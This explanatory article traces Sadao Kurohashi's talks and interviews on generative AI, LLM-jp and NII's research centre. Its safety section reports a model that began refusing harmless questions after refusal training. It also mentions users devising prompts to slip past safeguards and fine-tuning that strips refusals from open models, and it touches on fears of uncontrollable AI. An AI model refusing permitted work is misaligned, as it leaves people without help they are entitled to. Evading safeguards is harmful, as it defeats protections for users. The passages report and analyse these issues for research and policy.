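# Sadao Kurohashi's interviews and talks on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

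## Who Sadao Kurohashi is and where he has spoken about generative AI

Sadao Kurohashi is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He heads the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, a publicly funded research institute that serves Japan's universities. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and since March 2023 Kurohashi has been explaining generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, to Japanese teachers, librarians, civil servants and journalists. He also leads a project to build Japanese models that anyone can inspect.

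Kurohashi received his doctorate in engineering from Kyoto University in 1994 and became a professor in its Graduate School of Informatics in April 2006, according to his speaker biography in IPSJ's conference programme, *FIT2026 第25回情報科学技術フォーラム* (2026). He became head of NII in April 2023 while keeping a specially appointed professorship at Kyoto. Since April 2026 NII has been his only post. His slides for the Science Council of Japan, *生成AIに関する提言に向けて* (2024), list him as a council member and as president of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. So he speaks about generative AI partly as a scholar and partly as an administrator whose institute needs public money to work on it.

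### How he explains a language model

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that gives the probability of the next word from the words before it. Kurohashi explains this using an apple as an example, both in his March 2023 talk on online education in universities, *ChatGPTの仕組みと社会へのインパクト* (2023), and in a July 2024 lecture in Karuizawa, *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか* (2024).

The slide begins with an unfinished Japanese sentence, "I ... an apple". Japanese puts the verb last, so the missing verb is the next word. Below it stand five snippets from an imaginary corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns. In three of them the speaker ate the apple, in one the speaker bit it, and in one the speaker dreamed of hitting it. To get a probability, one divides the number of times the whole phrase occurs by the number of times its opening occurs:

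P(ate | I ... an apple) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

P(hit | I ... an apple) = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

The remaining 0.2 belongs to "bit". The early slides show only the formula; Kurohashi (2024) added the two values for a symposium that September.

Counting word sequences in a corpus works only for sequences of a few words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion different three-word sequences, some 400 times the number of words in the 300-billion-word corpus that Kurohashi offers as an example. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones will also be missing from the corpus, and every extra word of context makes an exact match less likely. If the opening phrase never appears in the corpus, the formula gives no answer. Counting also treats words as unrelated symbols, so even a thousand sentences about eating apples don't help predict what people do with mandarins. In the article *オープンデータと生成AI*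 ("Open Data and Generative AI"), Kurohashi (2025) recalls that models of this kind could take in the last few words at most, and says that "language model" was a rather grand name for them.

Researchers got past this by replacing each word with a vector, a long list of numbers. In the Karuizawa slides, Kurohashi shows how a program can learn these vectors with Word2Vec, a method from 2013. A small neural network (a set of connected simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters) takes the word "apple". It learns to output 1 for a word that occurs nearby, such as "eat", and 0 for a stand-in that does not, such as "run". The program adjusts the parameters slightly after each mistake. People also eat mandarins, so the vector for "mandarin" moves closer to the one for "apple", while the vector for "car" ends up elsewhere. What the network learns about one fruit then carries over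 to the other. Even if each word had 1,000 numbers with only two possible values each, there would be about 10^300 different positions.

Vectors represent the similarity of words. Handling long contexts also required attention, a technique from machine translation. The neural translators of 2014 read a sentence word by word and packed it into a running summary, from which they produced the translation. Attention let the program refer back to the original sentence while translating. In Kurohashi's example, the program is translating the Japanese for "I am a student" into English. When it reaches "student", it puts a weight of 0.7 on the Japanese word for student, 0.2 on the verb and 0.1 on "I". The Transformer, a translation design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, extended this by also computing weights between words in the same sentence and repeating the operation layer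 after layer. The network can therefore connect a word directly to another one far back in the text, without relying on a summary that loses information along the way.

OpenAI used the half of the Transformer that writes the translation as a language model and named it GPT. Training needs no labels, because the text supplies the right answers. Kurohashi illustrates this with a sentence about Japan's falling birth rate. The network predicts the second word from the first, then the third from the first two, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the parameters. The first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Very large networks like this, trained on huge amounts of text, are called large language models (LLMs). By January 2025, Kurohashi writes, LLMs normally handled a context of several thousand words, and Google's Gemini handled two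 million.

The apple formula still describes what such a model produces, a probability for each possible next word. Only the way of arriving at the number has changed, from a count to a calculation. But a model that continues text well is not yet a good assistant, since a question on the web is often followed by another question. Kurohashi's March 2023 slides set out how OpenAI got from GPT-3 to ChatGPT:

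- OpenAI collected prompts, the things people actually wanted to ask GPT-3.
- People wrote good answers to them, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those answers.
- GPT-3 then produced several answers to the same prompt, people ranked them, and a second model learned from the rankings to score an answer. This is the reward model.
- OpenAI trained GPT-3 further, by trial and error, towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

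The result was GPT-3.5, and the same procedure applied to conversation gave ChatGPT. In the 2025 article, Kurohashi credits this stage with lifting LLMs to their current level in one go, although he mentions only the pairs of questions and answers there, not the ranking. His September 2024 slides give 300 billion words for the first round of training and 77,000 examples for the second. In the Karuizawa lecture he also presents direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. His example is a person who has lost touch with their father and wants to get back in contact. One reply suggests an email and something warm to put in it, while the other recommends email and then asks why the person wants to know.

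### LLM-jp

In March 2023, Kurohashi argued that Japan needed an open LLM of its own. At the time, OpenAI had not published the corpus behind ChatGPT or the details of GPT-4. That May, NII brought together about 30 natural language processing researchers in a volunteer study group called LLM-jp. Unusually for the field, the group publishes its models, data, tools and documents, including its discussions and failures, and anyone who accepts this may join.

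LLM-jp grew quickly. NII Today's *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023), an issue of the institute's magazine, reports over 300 participants in August 2023. Kurohashi put the number above 1,000 in NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024), which announced the centre (LLMC) he has directed since April 2024. A later issue of the magazine, NII Today's *Collaboration over Competition* (2024), reports over 1,600 by July 2024. Kurohashi's slides for a November 2025 symposium, *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC* (2025), give 2,500. The latest count, from NII's *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* (2026), is over 2,700 on 1 April 2026. The newcomers included specialists in high-performance computing, companies that build or use AI, doctors and lawyers.

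The group's 2,700 members probably do much less work than that number suggests. When the group met on 21 April 2026, with a status report from Kurohashi first on the programme, LLM-jp (2026) recorded 14 people in the room and 68 online, about 3 per cent of the membership. One meeting is a small sample, and many other members may follow the project through its online channels, but the membership figure seems to reflect interest more than labour. At the November 2025 symposium, Kurohashi counted about 20 project researchers and 50 graduate research assistants, which is a better guide to the size of the core. The organisation has also grown more modestly than its membership, from four teams in 2023 (data, model building, evaluation and computing) to nine working groups, including groups for safety, dialogue and robots' interaction with the physical world.

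### What remains of his talks and interviews

Most of the public record is lecture slides. Besides the talks already mentioned, it includes slides for a council of the National Diet Library, *生成AIをめぐる目まぐるしい状況* (2023), and for a committee of the education ministry, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成」について* (2024). He often reuses material. His slides from an emergency panel of language researchers in March 2023 reappear in the September 2024 symposium talk and in LLM-jp (2025), a talk to biologists, which helps establish what he showed at the panel.

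At the September 2024 symposium, Kurohashi listed the classic problems of his field, from parsing to translation and dialogue, under the heading "All solved!?". Several slides followed on "eel sentences", a stock puzzle of Japanese grammar in which a diner orders eel by saying what is literally "I am an eel", and a translator has to recognise that the diner is ordering. The list then reappeared with the same "!?". He may have meant that the problems were solved, that they were nearly solved, or that the audience should be suspicious of the claim. We can't tell which without knowing what he said while showing the slides. Forecasts and warnings that appear only as headings call for the same caution.

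Kurohashi wrote the January 2025 article himself, in full sentences, for the magazine of AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing. So on topics that both the article and the slides cover, the article is better evidence of his reasoning, at least as of that date.

His interviews are more readable than the slides, though the settings were friendly. Tatsuya Tsujimura of the news agency Kyodo interviewed him and the roboticist Tetsuya Ogata for the September 2023 issue of NII's magazine, and Kazuki Yoshikawa of the business newspaper Nikkei interviewed him a year later. The masthead of the 2023 issue names Kurohashi as publisher, and Tsujimura ends by hoping that LLM-jp will be a driving force for Japanese information science. The questions mostly invite Kurohashi to describe his plans. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what NII wanted the public to know, but they do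 little to show how his claims would stand up to a sceptic.

The same issue prints six questions and answers from a press conference on 28 July 2023. Some of the questions are harder, such as those on copyright and on whether larger models might develop in unintended ways. The answers are labelled "Summary by NII PR Team", so they are a reasonable guide to his positions at the time but not to his exact words. A third interview, *〝言語理解〟というAIの本質* (2025), appeared in the spring issue of a magazine published by the company that runs Tokyo's urban expressways. It starts with what AI is and assumes no technical knowledge.

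The record is weakest on independent press coverage. The English *Media* page of NII's research centre has a single entry, from May 2026, which links to a report in the online outlet Science Japan on a new model trained on 12 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that an LLM processes. Given his position, Nikkei or the public broadcaster NHK may well have interviewed him, but no openly readable text of such an interview has surfaced, and the Nikkei interview that can be read is Yoshikawa's, in NII's own magazine. For his most recent major lecture, on 2 September 2026, the conference programme has only an abstract, which covers AI agents, AI in scientific research and what trustworthy generative AI still lacks.

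## 2023: explaining ChatGPT and calling for an open Japanese model

On 3 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Kurohashi introduced the chatbot to an online symposium for university staff. He was then a professor in Kyoto and would take over NII four weeks later. His slides show ChatGPT writing headlines and essays, summarising, listing solutions to a problem and programming, followed by an explanation of the underlying language model. He then turned to the questions people were asking about ChatGPT.

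Kurohashi explained that ChatGPT is fluent because it is a language model, which produces likely continuations, and that it seems to know everything because the answers are somewhere in its web corpus. On whether it can be trusted, he gave two causes of falsehood. First, the model repeats lies in its corpus, although a stray false statement among hundreds of true ones does no harm because it barely shifts the probabilities. Second, the model may fail to output "I don't know" and generate an answer anyway out of momentum, which leads to hallucination, fluent output that isn't true. By November, *LLMをめぐる諸課題* (Kurohashi, 2023) gave only the second cause and tied it to questions whose answers aren't in the corpus.

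These are good first answers for people without a technical background. But nobody outside OpenAI could check them against ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI kept the training corpus secret. Outsiders could only guess whether a particular false answer came from a bad web page or a gap in the data. Kurohashi pointed to the new version of Microsoft's Bing, which combined OpenAI's technology with web search and displayed references. Those references help if the reader checks them.

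He compared ChatGPT's role in education to that of calculators and machine translation. He argued that teachers need to restrict its use to some extent in the early stages of learning, but that from a certain point students should use it actively and learn to think critically about what it produces. He expected software for detecting AI-written text to improve, for instance through watermarks (hidden patterns in the output), but did not think detection would solve the underlying problem.

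The calculator comparison is weaker than it first seems, because a calculator does one narrow job and doesn't make up answers, whereas ChatGPT can write the whole essay and get it wrong. At the next symposium in the series, on 29 March, the English-teaching specialist Toshiyuki Kanamaru (2023), in *ChatGPTが語学（英語）教育に与えるインパクト*, referred the audience to Kurohashi's lecture for how ChatGPT works but was more worried about the consequences. Kanamaru thought ChatGPT could overturn both the use of writing to assess students and the purpose of learning, because the tool is more capable than the learner. Kurohashi's early restrictions are presumably meant for students who can't yet judge what they are reading. Teachers would most need to know when that stage ends, but his slides don't indicate this.

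Kurohashi ended the lecture by saying it was unhealthy for a few organisations to control research on large language models. He cited an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that the company was starting to limit its idea of openness. He also referred to slides from the Matsuo Laboratory at the University of Tokyo (2023), *AIの進化と日本の戦略*, which describe the field as a war of scale and list models from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Google with up to 540 billion parameters. In a magazine column that May, *データ基盤から知識基盤へ*, Kurohashi (2023) noted that such models require enormous computing resources and called it a big problem that a few overseas companies were coming to dominate the field.

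### The panel of 14 March

Eleven days after the lecture, the Association for Natural Language Processing held a forty-minute emergency panel, "Will ChatGPT end natural language processing?", at its annual conference. Kurohashi answered "YES" to the question in the title.

Kurohashi thought the field's traditional tasks would end. Some of these involve analysing sentences, such as splitting Japanese text into words, working out the grammar and filling in what the speaker left out. Others, such as summarising, translation and dialogue, are closer to products. He expected ChatGPT, combined with older methods, to deal with them over one to several years.

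This was a considerable concession, since Kurohashi had spent much of his career building tools of this kind. His talk *ニューラル自然言語処理の進展と社会課題への取り組み* (Kurohashi, 2022), given on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, had one slide out of 43 on the chatbot. In the same talk he presented a new program for analysing Japanese sentences, and argued that such analysis was still useful for exploring a mass of text without a fixed goal, for example to find out what customers are unhappy about. ChatGPT seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, within three months.

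He did not think researchers would run out of work. He expected the "new" natural language processing to move closer to people and society, and to deal with its links to neuroscience, human emotions, how people come to understand and accept something, the education of a generation that grows up with AI, and the reliability of information. He wondered whether anyone would still call this natural language processing. Another panellist, Hitomi Yanaka of the University of Tokyo, asked whether ChatGPT understands language systematically, the way a person who understands "John loves Ann" can also understand "Ann loves John". Performance on the old tasks doesn't settle that question.

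Kurohashi's closing slide told colleagues that there was no point in running ChatGPT down and that they should all build an open LLM together. Akiko Aizawa, NII's vice director-general, later credited the panel in NII Today with spurring researchers to join forces, which they did in LLM-jp two months after the panel. LLM-jp trained its first model on 96 graphics processors, far fewer than the tens of thousands given as necessary in a diagram Kurohashi had shown at the panel. The diagram was drawn up for a committee of the Japan Science and Technology Agency after interviews with dozens of researchers.

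### Did the model have to be Japanese?

In the panel slides, Kurohashi concluded that Japan needed its own open LLM, trained on enough good Japanese text, with English added. His reasons were that LLMs should be completely open, that ChatGPT's corpus contained very little Japanese, and that Japan had to consider its culture and economic security. But some of these reasons support a model that anyone can inspect, others a model trained on more Japanese text, and others a model that Japan controls.

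Kurohashi made his fullest case for openness in the September 2023 Kyodo interview, published in NII Today. He told Tatsuya Tsujimura that ChatGPT was "like a black box" because outsiders knew neither what text OpenAI had trained it on nor what kind of network it used. They couldn't tell what an answer was based on, and an answer might infringe someone's copyright without anyone noticing. With a public corpus, researchers could at least count the sentences resembling a question and study how hallucinations arise. LLM-jp put this into practice with corpus search. Understanding what happens inside the network would come later, and he called it a very challenging goal.

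None of this requires a Japanese model, since a fully documented model from France or Canada would be just as useful for studying hallucination and would also reduce the dominance of a few companies. Open models from abroad already existed. At the March panel, Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University listed a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT and a 20-billion-parameter chat model called OpenChatKit, both available to download. A downloadable model falls short of what Kurohashi wanted if its developers don't release the training text, but that is an argument for more openness, whatever the developers' language or nationality.

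The shortage of Japanese text in GPT-3's training data is a better reason to build a Japanese model, though foreign developers could also fix it. In the November talk, Kurohashi said that Japanese made up 0.11 per cent of GPT-3's corpus, which is about 330 million of the 300 billion words he gives for its training. LLM-jp's first model, LLM-jp-13B, was trained on several hundred times as much Japanese, 145 billion tokens, which was roughly half its total.

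A small share of Japanese in the training corpus is a reason to expect weaker Japanese, and Kurohashi did find ChatGPT's Japanese inferior to its English. It is much weaker evidence about whether a separate national model would do better. OpenAI could also add Japanese text, and its models were improving anyway. In his August slides for the National Diet Library's council, Kurohashi noted that GPT-4 was much better across languages than its predecessors. At the panel, Suzuki had listed ChatGPT's strong performance in languages other than English as a mystery. By Kurohashi's account, LLM-jp-13B performed about as well as existing Japanese models.

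Kurohashi mentions culture in his slides but doesn't elaborate. Aizawa gave some of the argument in NII Today. She feared for Japan's identity in an age of data-led science if the country remained passive. She also observed that researchers competing to publish in prestigious journals have no motivation to focus on Japan. This is a good case for paying people in Japan to collect and select Japanese material. But if they published it, foreign developers could train on it too, and the culture would be represented without a Japanese model.

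Japanese control matters most for economic security. Isao Echizen, who runs NII's work on detecting fake media, explained in the same issue that a foreign supplier could stop providing its service or cut back its functions whenever that suited it. By November some providers were considering servers in Japan and certification under ISMAP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, but Kurohashi said the economic-security concern remained. That seems right, because a server in Tokyo doesn't change who makes decisions about the product. An open foreign model solves part of this, since nobody abroad can switch off a copy that a Japanese institute has downloaded, though its developer can still decline to publish the next version.

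On this argument, Japan needs the ability to build a model, which takes trained people, data and computers. Building its own is a sensible way to acquire that ability, and publishing the model lets more people learn from the work. This is a stronger case for LLM-jp than the claim that only a Japanese model can serve Japanese users, and it fits with Kurohashi's other comments to Kyodo. He said there were limits to what Japan could do alone, so he planned to work with at least Asia and Europe once it had enough computing power. He also said small projects stood no chance against the big American companies, either intellectually or financially.

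In August 2023, Kurohashi aimed to release a 13-billion-parameter model that autumn and a 175-billion-parameter model by the end of the fiscal year, in March 2024. The smaller model appeared on 20 October, but the larger one missed its deadline. Kurohashi (2024), in *LLM-jp*, reports that work on the larger model started in November 2023 and that a training run under an economy ministry programme followed from April 2024.

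### The July press briefing

The *Yomiuri Shimbun* ran a story on 21 June whose headline described a Japanese team dissecting the principles of AI to overcome its defects. On 28 July, Kurohashi took questions at the press conference summarised in NII Today. A notice from LLM-jp records an *Asahi Shimbun* article on 5 September about the unexplained "cleverness" of language models.

One journalist asked whether the sudden improvement in GPT meant that quantity had turned into quality. Kurohashi replied that in a sense it did. He said that when developers increase the number of parameters ten or a hundred times, performance on tasks such as summarising or answering questions leaps at some point. Researchers had seen this leap at 175 billion parameters on many tasks. This mattered for his own plans because LLM-jp had also adopted 175 billion as its target.

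However, a sudden jump in a test score doesn't have to mean that the model itself changed suddenly. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1 per cent of such tasks. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a sudden jump in the result. Training data also matters, not just the number of parameters. A table in Kurohashi's December 2022 talk includes DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3, but more than four times as much training text. Kurohashi himself stressed at the briefing that the corpus must grow with the model and that better data makes a better model. So 175 billion parameters was a reasonable target for a group that wanted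 to study models like GPT-3, but there was little reason to treat it as a threshold of intelligence.

Copyright was a practical problem for LLM-jp, which planned to start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Kurohashi thought the archive probably already contained newspaper articles. He wanted to put newspaper text into a model and see whether it came out word for word or in digested form, and hoped publishers would cooperate. Five days later, he explained the law to the library council. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows developers to train AI on copyrighted works, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright holder's interests. To him, the important question was how often a model produces something that both derives from a particular work and closely resembles it. He personally thought the problem was serious for illustrations but that text probably didn't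 reach the level of unreasonable harm.

That was a guess, as he acknowledged by adding that researchers first had to understand how LLMs work. He also had a stake in the answer, since he hoped to get more text from publishers. In the same issue of NII Today, the Nikkei writer Junichi Taki mentions that Japan's newspaper association was already objecting to unauthorised use of news by generative AI. A model can also hurt a newspaper without copying a sentence, if people read its summary of the news instead of the paper. Kurohashi's proposed experiment would not detect this kind of harm.

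Another journalist asked whether something unintended might emerge as models grew. Kurohashi called this a very difficult question and said nobody could completely rule out anything, including a model becoming conscious and harming people. He added that a model could also do harm without being conscious, because it may comply if someone prompts it to harm humanity. He compared this to the debate about knives, which people can use to cook or to injure someone, and called for a social framework for safe use.

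The separation is useful because we can worry about harm without first settling what consciousness is. The knife comparison is less helpful because it suits the case of a bad user with a good tool, and the journalist had asked about things that nobody intended. We also understand how knives work, whereas Kurohashi told the library council in August that LLMs tell "smooth lies" and that even researchers in his field did not understand the principle behind them, including what makes them clever. Rules about use can deal with foreseeable misuse, but they are a poor defence against behaviour that developers can't predict.

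### The Einstein forecast

The last question printed from the briefing was whether a model would eventually stop producing new answers unless people kept writing new material. Kurohashi expected it to answer within the scope of its knowledge. He didn't expect sudden insights from it, and thought it unlikely that a language model could ever have creative insights like Einstein's. But he thought it might combine knowledge from different fields. For example, medical researchers may be stuck on a problem that engineers already have the technology to solve, and a treatment could become possible once someone also resolves a legal issue. A model with knowledge of all three fields could suggest the treatment.

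The forecast that AI could link ideas was close to what Kurohashi had proposed in the May column. He had argued that specialists are amateurs outside their own fields and that Japan should build a "knowledge infrastructure" to connect ideas across fields automatically. The published summary gives no reason why AI should be able to link ideas but not have insight. Kurohashi had been more open in the March lecture, where he described the models' ability to generalise and draw analogies as unknown and thought that something close to creation might happen if they could connect knowledge widely enough.

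Three years later, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The analysis found no support for the idea that AI was merely good at searching for counterexamples, which could have defended Kurohashi's forecast. AI also seems to have done more than recombine known ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve many optimisation problems even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof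 introduces a completely new construction.

Kurohashi's doubt about sudden insight therefore looks wrong, at least in mathematics. The journalist had asked only whether a model could produce new answers without people writing them first, and by the end of 2026 it could. The comparison with Einstein is still defensible if taken literally, because people had already stated these problems and a computer can check a finished proof, whereas Einstein changed which questions physicists asked about space and time and then had to wait for observations.

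## 2024: transparency, safety and a new research centre

The LLMC opened in April 2024 with funding from the education ministry. That summer, Kurohashi explained its plans to Kazuki Yoshikawa of Nikkei for the September issue of NII Today. He went into more detail than in his other interviews about how researchers might make a language model transparent and safe.

He described three research themes. First, the centre would build LLMs for research, along with the corpora and computing systems they need. Second, it would work on transparency and reliability through seven projects, including safety measures based on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. Third, it would try to make models more advanced through lighter versions and new network designs. About 30 people were involved in the research. The centre had 700 million yen a year for five years, or 3.5 billion yen in total,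 excluding computing, for which the government had set aside another 4 billion yen.

The centre kept LLM-jp's policy of publishing everything, including failures, although a diagram printed with the interview shows exceptions for some work on data and some joint research with companies. Earlier that summer, Kurohashi had told the Science Council that some data, such as companies' internal records and sensitive personal information, could reasonably stay closed.

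Kurohashi had made the case for public funding in May, in his slides for the education ministry's committee. He argued that companies on their own could build models of around 10 billion parameters but not around 100 billion, and could not take adequate safety measures. He expected models that also handle images to make this harder still. He therefore argued that universities and companies should pool their efforts, which would give every company a better starting point for developing something distinctive.

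He must have meant Japanese companies, since OpenAI had long since passed 100 billion parameters with GPT-3. Even then, his claim is mostly about money, because NII couldn't have paid for a model of that size without government funding either. His argument is stronger on safety, because every developer can use a published set of safety tests, while a single company has little reason to pay for something its competitors will get for free.

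### Snapshots of a model in training

Kurohashi gave Yoshikawa two ideas for making LLMs more transparent. One was to save copies of a model at intervals during training, which takes tens of thousands of steps, each with a new batch of text. Researchers can then see, for example, how the model's representation of meaning changed.

Kurohashi had shown an early example in his July lecture in Karuizawa. The study used 11 snapshots of LLM-jp-13B, taken about 9,000 steps apart, and 100 pairs of words such as "apple" and its Japanese equivalent. It tracked how similar the vectors for the words in each pair became during training. If they converge, the model may be storing a meaning in much the same place whatever the language.

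Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, took this further by studying six training snapshots of a smaller LLM-jp model. To find which texts activated which parts of the model's internal state, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents that state as a few active "features" out of 32,768. After 100 steps, the features responded to seemingly random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a particular word in one language, such as the Japanese for "equipment". By the final step, 988,240, some responded to an idea in both languages, such as a passage that defines a term. The model seems to have learned English and Japanese separately before connecting them.

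This result comes from one small model, and the researchers sorted the features into words and concepts by hand, using only 100 features per snapshot. Still, it shows something about how a bilingual model develops that they couldn't have learned without the snapshots. It also suggests Kurohashi was a little too pessimistic in the interview when he called it nearly impossible to observe how a neural network processes information. Researchers elsewhere have used the snapshots too. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compares LLM-jp with three English-centred models that also came with snapshots, so LLM-jp's contribution was its even mix of Japanese and English.

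### Corpus search and the catfish

Kurohashi's other idea was corpus search. After the model answers a question, a program searches the training corpus for similar text and shows where it came from. He told Yoshikawa that this lets users know the basis for an answer, and repeated his hope from 2023 that it would help explain hallucination.

The magazine illustrates this with an answer about catfish and earthquakes. The search covers a corpus of 260 billion tokens and returns a passage from the Japanese Wikipedia article on earthquakes. According to the passage, people in Japan traditionally believed that a giant catfish deep underground caused earthquakes by thrashing, but there is no evidence that catfish can predict them. The label on the result gives the dataset, the page's address and the training step at which the model processed it (28,955 of 61,000). Another result, processed at step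 168, is a page from the Geological Survey of Japan that mentions the saying that catfish become restless before an earthquake.

The Wikipedia article may not be the source of the answer. The step numbers show that the catfish story appeared almost at the start of training, long before the article appeared nearly halfway through. The training data probably included the story on many other pages too. To find out whether the article mattered, one would have to retrain the model without it and check whether the answer changed. A text that shares few words with the answer might also have had a large effect, for instance by teaching the model how to explain a folk belief.

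Checking saved snapshots of the model is a partial test that takes less computing. If a copy saved before step 28,955 gives the same answer, the model didn't need the Wikipedia article to learn it. If the answer appears only in later copies, the article still may not be responsible, because the model trains on so much other text between snapshots. NII saved a copy of the 172-billion-parameter model that followed every 1,000 steps, or about every 7 billion tokens.

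Later research supports this caution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with an answer and picks out the longer and more unusual ones, typically in about four and a half seconds. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared ordinary text search with a method that estimates how much each training text changed the model's predictions. Text search was better at finding passages that contain the relevant fact, while the estimation method was better at finding the texts that influenced the model. These two sets of texts matched more closely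 as models grew and trained on more text, which is mildly encouraging for corpus search.

The latest comparison, Schoenegger and Roth's *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), is less encouraging. They tested 12 ways of tracing answers to training data by checking how well one method's scores predicted which of two texts another method would rank higher. When word-overlap methods were used to predict the rankings of methods based on the model's own calculations, accuracy was never consistently above 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Word overlap often picked up repeated phrases in the instructions rather than the task itself. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and examples from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they don't directly test a search through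 web pages. Still, they give little reason to think that a similar text is usually the influential one.

So Kurohashi claimed too much when he said that corpus search reveals the basis of an answer. The search is still useful, because a reader who follows the catfish answer to Wikipedia learns that the belief has no scientific support, which is worth knowing whether or not the model learned from that page.

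### Copyright

Kurohashi also saw corpus search as a way to ease the conflict with newspapers over copyright. If an AI service showed which articles its output drew on, he argued, interested users could go to the originals, and both sides would benefit. In July he had made a broader proposal to the Science Council, under which developers would be free to train on openly available material, such as web pages and academic papers. For works that need more care, they would use only about a third to a half for training and link to the training data in the output. It is unclear from his slide whether he meant a third to a half of each work or of a whole collection.

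The links would help readers check the news, but they are a weak basis for a deal with publishers. Several newspapers may report the same event in similar words, and the search would favour whichever wording happened to be closest to the answer. People might also still read the AI's summary instead of the newspaper.

There is also a legal obstacle. In *LLM-jp-4*, a technical report that Kurohashi co-wrote, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sort training data by what the group may do with it. One category covers texts that the group may use to train public models but may not show in search results. A search tool that follows this rule can't lead users to those texts, which may well include works whose owners are most concerned about their rights.

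### Refusals, toxic text and hallucination

On safety, Kurohashi suggested that the centre could publish and keep updating a dataset for training models not to answer harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb. Work had already begun on this dataset, AnswerCarefully, which pairs harmful questions in Japanese with suitable replies. Fine-tuning a model on these pairs makes it more likely to refuse such questions. By August 2024 the centre had released about 2,000 pairs.

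He admitted that this might "become a game of cat-and-mouse", as users invent clever prompts to get around the restrictions. In the magazine's Japanese edition, Satoshi Sekine, who led the safety group, described another problem. After training on about 200 of the examples, a model started refusing harmless questions it had previously answered. Changes to the training reduced this only slightly. Sekine pointed out that a model that refuses everything would be safe, but nobody would trust it.

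The centre's 172-billion-parameter model later failed 7 of 181 safety questions, or about 4 per cent. According to NII's release announcement, *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, this was better than a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the questions came from AnswerCarefully itself, so the score mainly shows how the model handles the kinds of request its developers had anticipated. It's much weaker evidence of how the model handles the clever prompts that worried Kurohashi, and NII said it couldn't guarantee safety.

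His more ambitious proposal was to have models clean up their own training data. A model that understood text well enough would flag toxic material in the corpus it had learned from, and developers would leave that material out of the next training run. This might help developers keep up with users who find new ways around safeguards, because a prompt can't easily extract something the model never learned. It also suits open models, because users can remove refusals with some further training, but would have to find the missing knowledge before they could add it back.

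The difficulty is deciding what to remove. A page about a poison may help a murderer or a doctor, and a model trained without toxic language may be worse at recognising it. The volume of text is less of an obstacle. For LLM-jp-4, the group used an existing model to grade 450,000 web documents for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over 24.5 billion documents in about a day and a half. A filter for toxic text could work in the same way, although it would remove some harmless text and miss some toxic text.

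In Karuizawa, Kurohashi said that hallucination could not be reduced to zero, so people needed to choose suitable uses and think critically. He saw the greatest gains where users know the subject better than the AI and treat it as an assistant. This is sensible advice, but it leaves out many people who turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. He added that as AI became more accurate, whether to leave expert decisions to it, in medicine for example, would depend on what society accepted, as with self-driving cars.

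### The warning about closed research

Near the end of the interview, Kurohashi discussed the American and Chinese companies leading the field, many of which worked in secret. He warned that an AI beyond human control might suddenly appear from research that the public could not see. He said it was becoming hard to imagine the state of generative AI even one or two years ahead, so researchers needed a place to build LLMs together, understand them deeply and make forecasts.

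Secrecy does make such a surprise more likely, since fewer people can notice a problem. In July, Kurohashi had shown the Science Council a headline about current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. But publishing a Japanese model doesn't make other developers less secretive. The LLMC can train people to assess other systems and study faults that LLMs share. It's less likely to discover dangers that appear only in the most capable models, because it doesn't have one.

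Openness also reduces a developer's control over its model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the parameters, it can't take the copies back, and anyone with a copy and some computing power can train the model to stop refusing requests.

Kurohashi was aware of this objection. His Science Council slides list twelve recommendations on AI from the national academies of the G7 countries, one of which describes a complex trade-off between the benefits of large open-source models and the risk of misuse. He was helping the council plan a policy recommendation, whose outline assigned this point to a chapter on threats. A few slides later he argued for openness without mentioning the trade-off again. Neither the interview nor his other slides from that year answer the objection.

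Two years later, in the LLM-jp-4 report, Kurohashi and his co-authors argued that restrictions in a model's licence may not prevent misuse, because people with bad intentions can ignore them, while vague prohibitions may deter honest users. That is a good argument against restrictive licences, but it doesn't address whether a developer should release a dangerous model at all. That question is more pressing if, as they concede, a licence offers little protection.

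NII hasn't always been so permissive in practice. The fine-tuned version of its 172-billion-parameter model is openly available, but users need approval to download the raw version, and LLM-jp restricts its redistribution and some uses.

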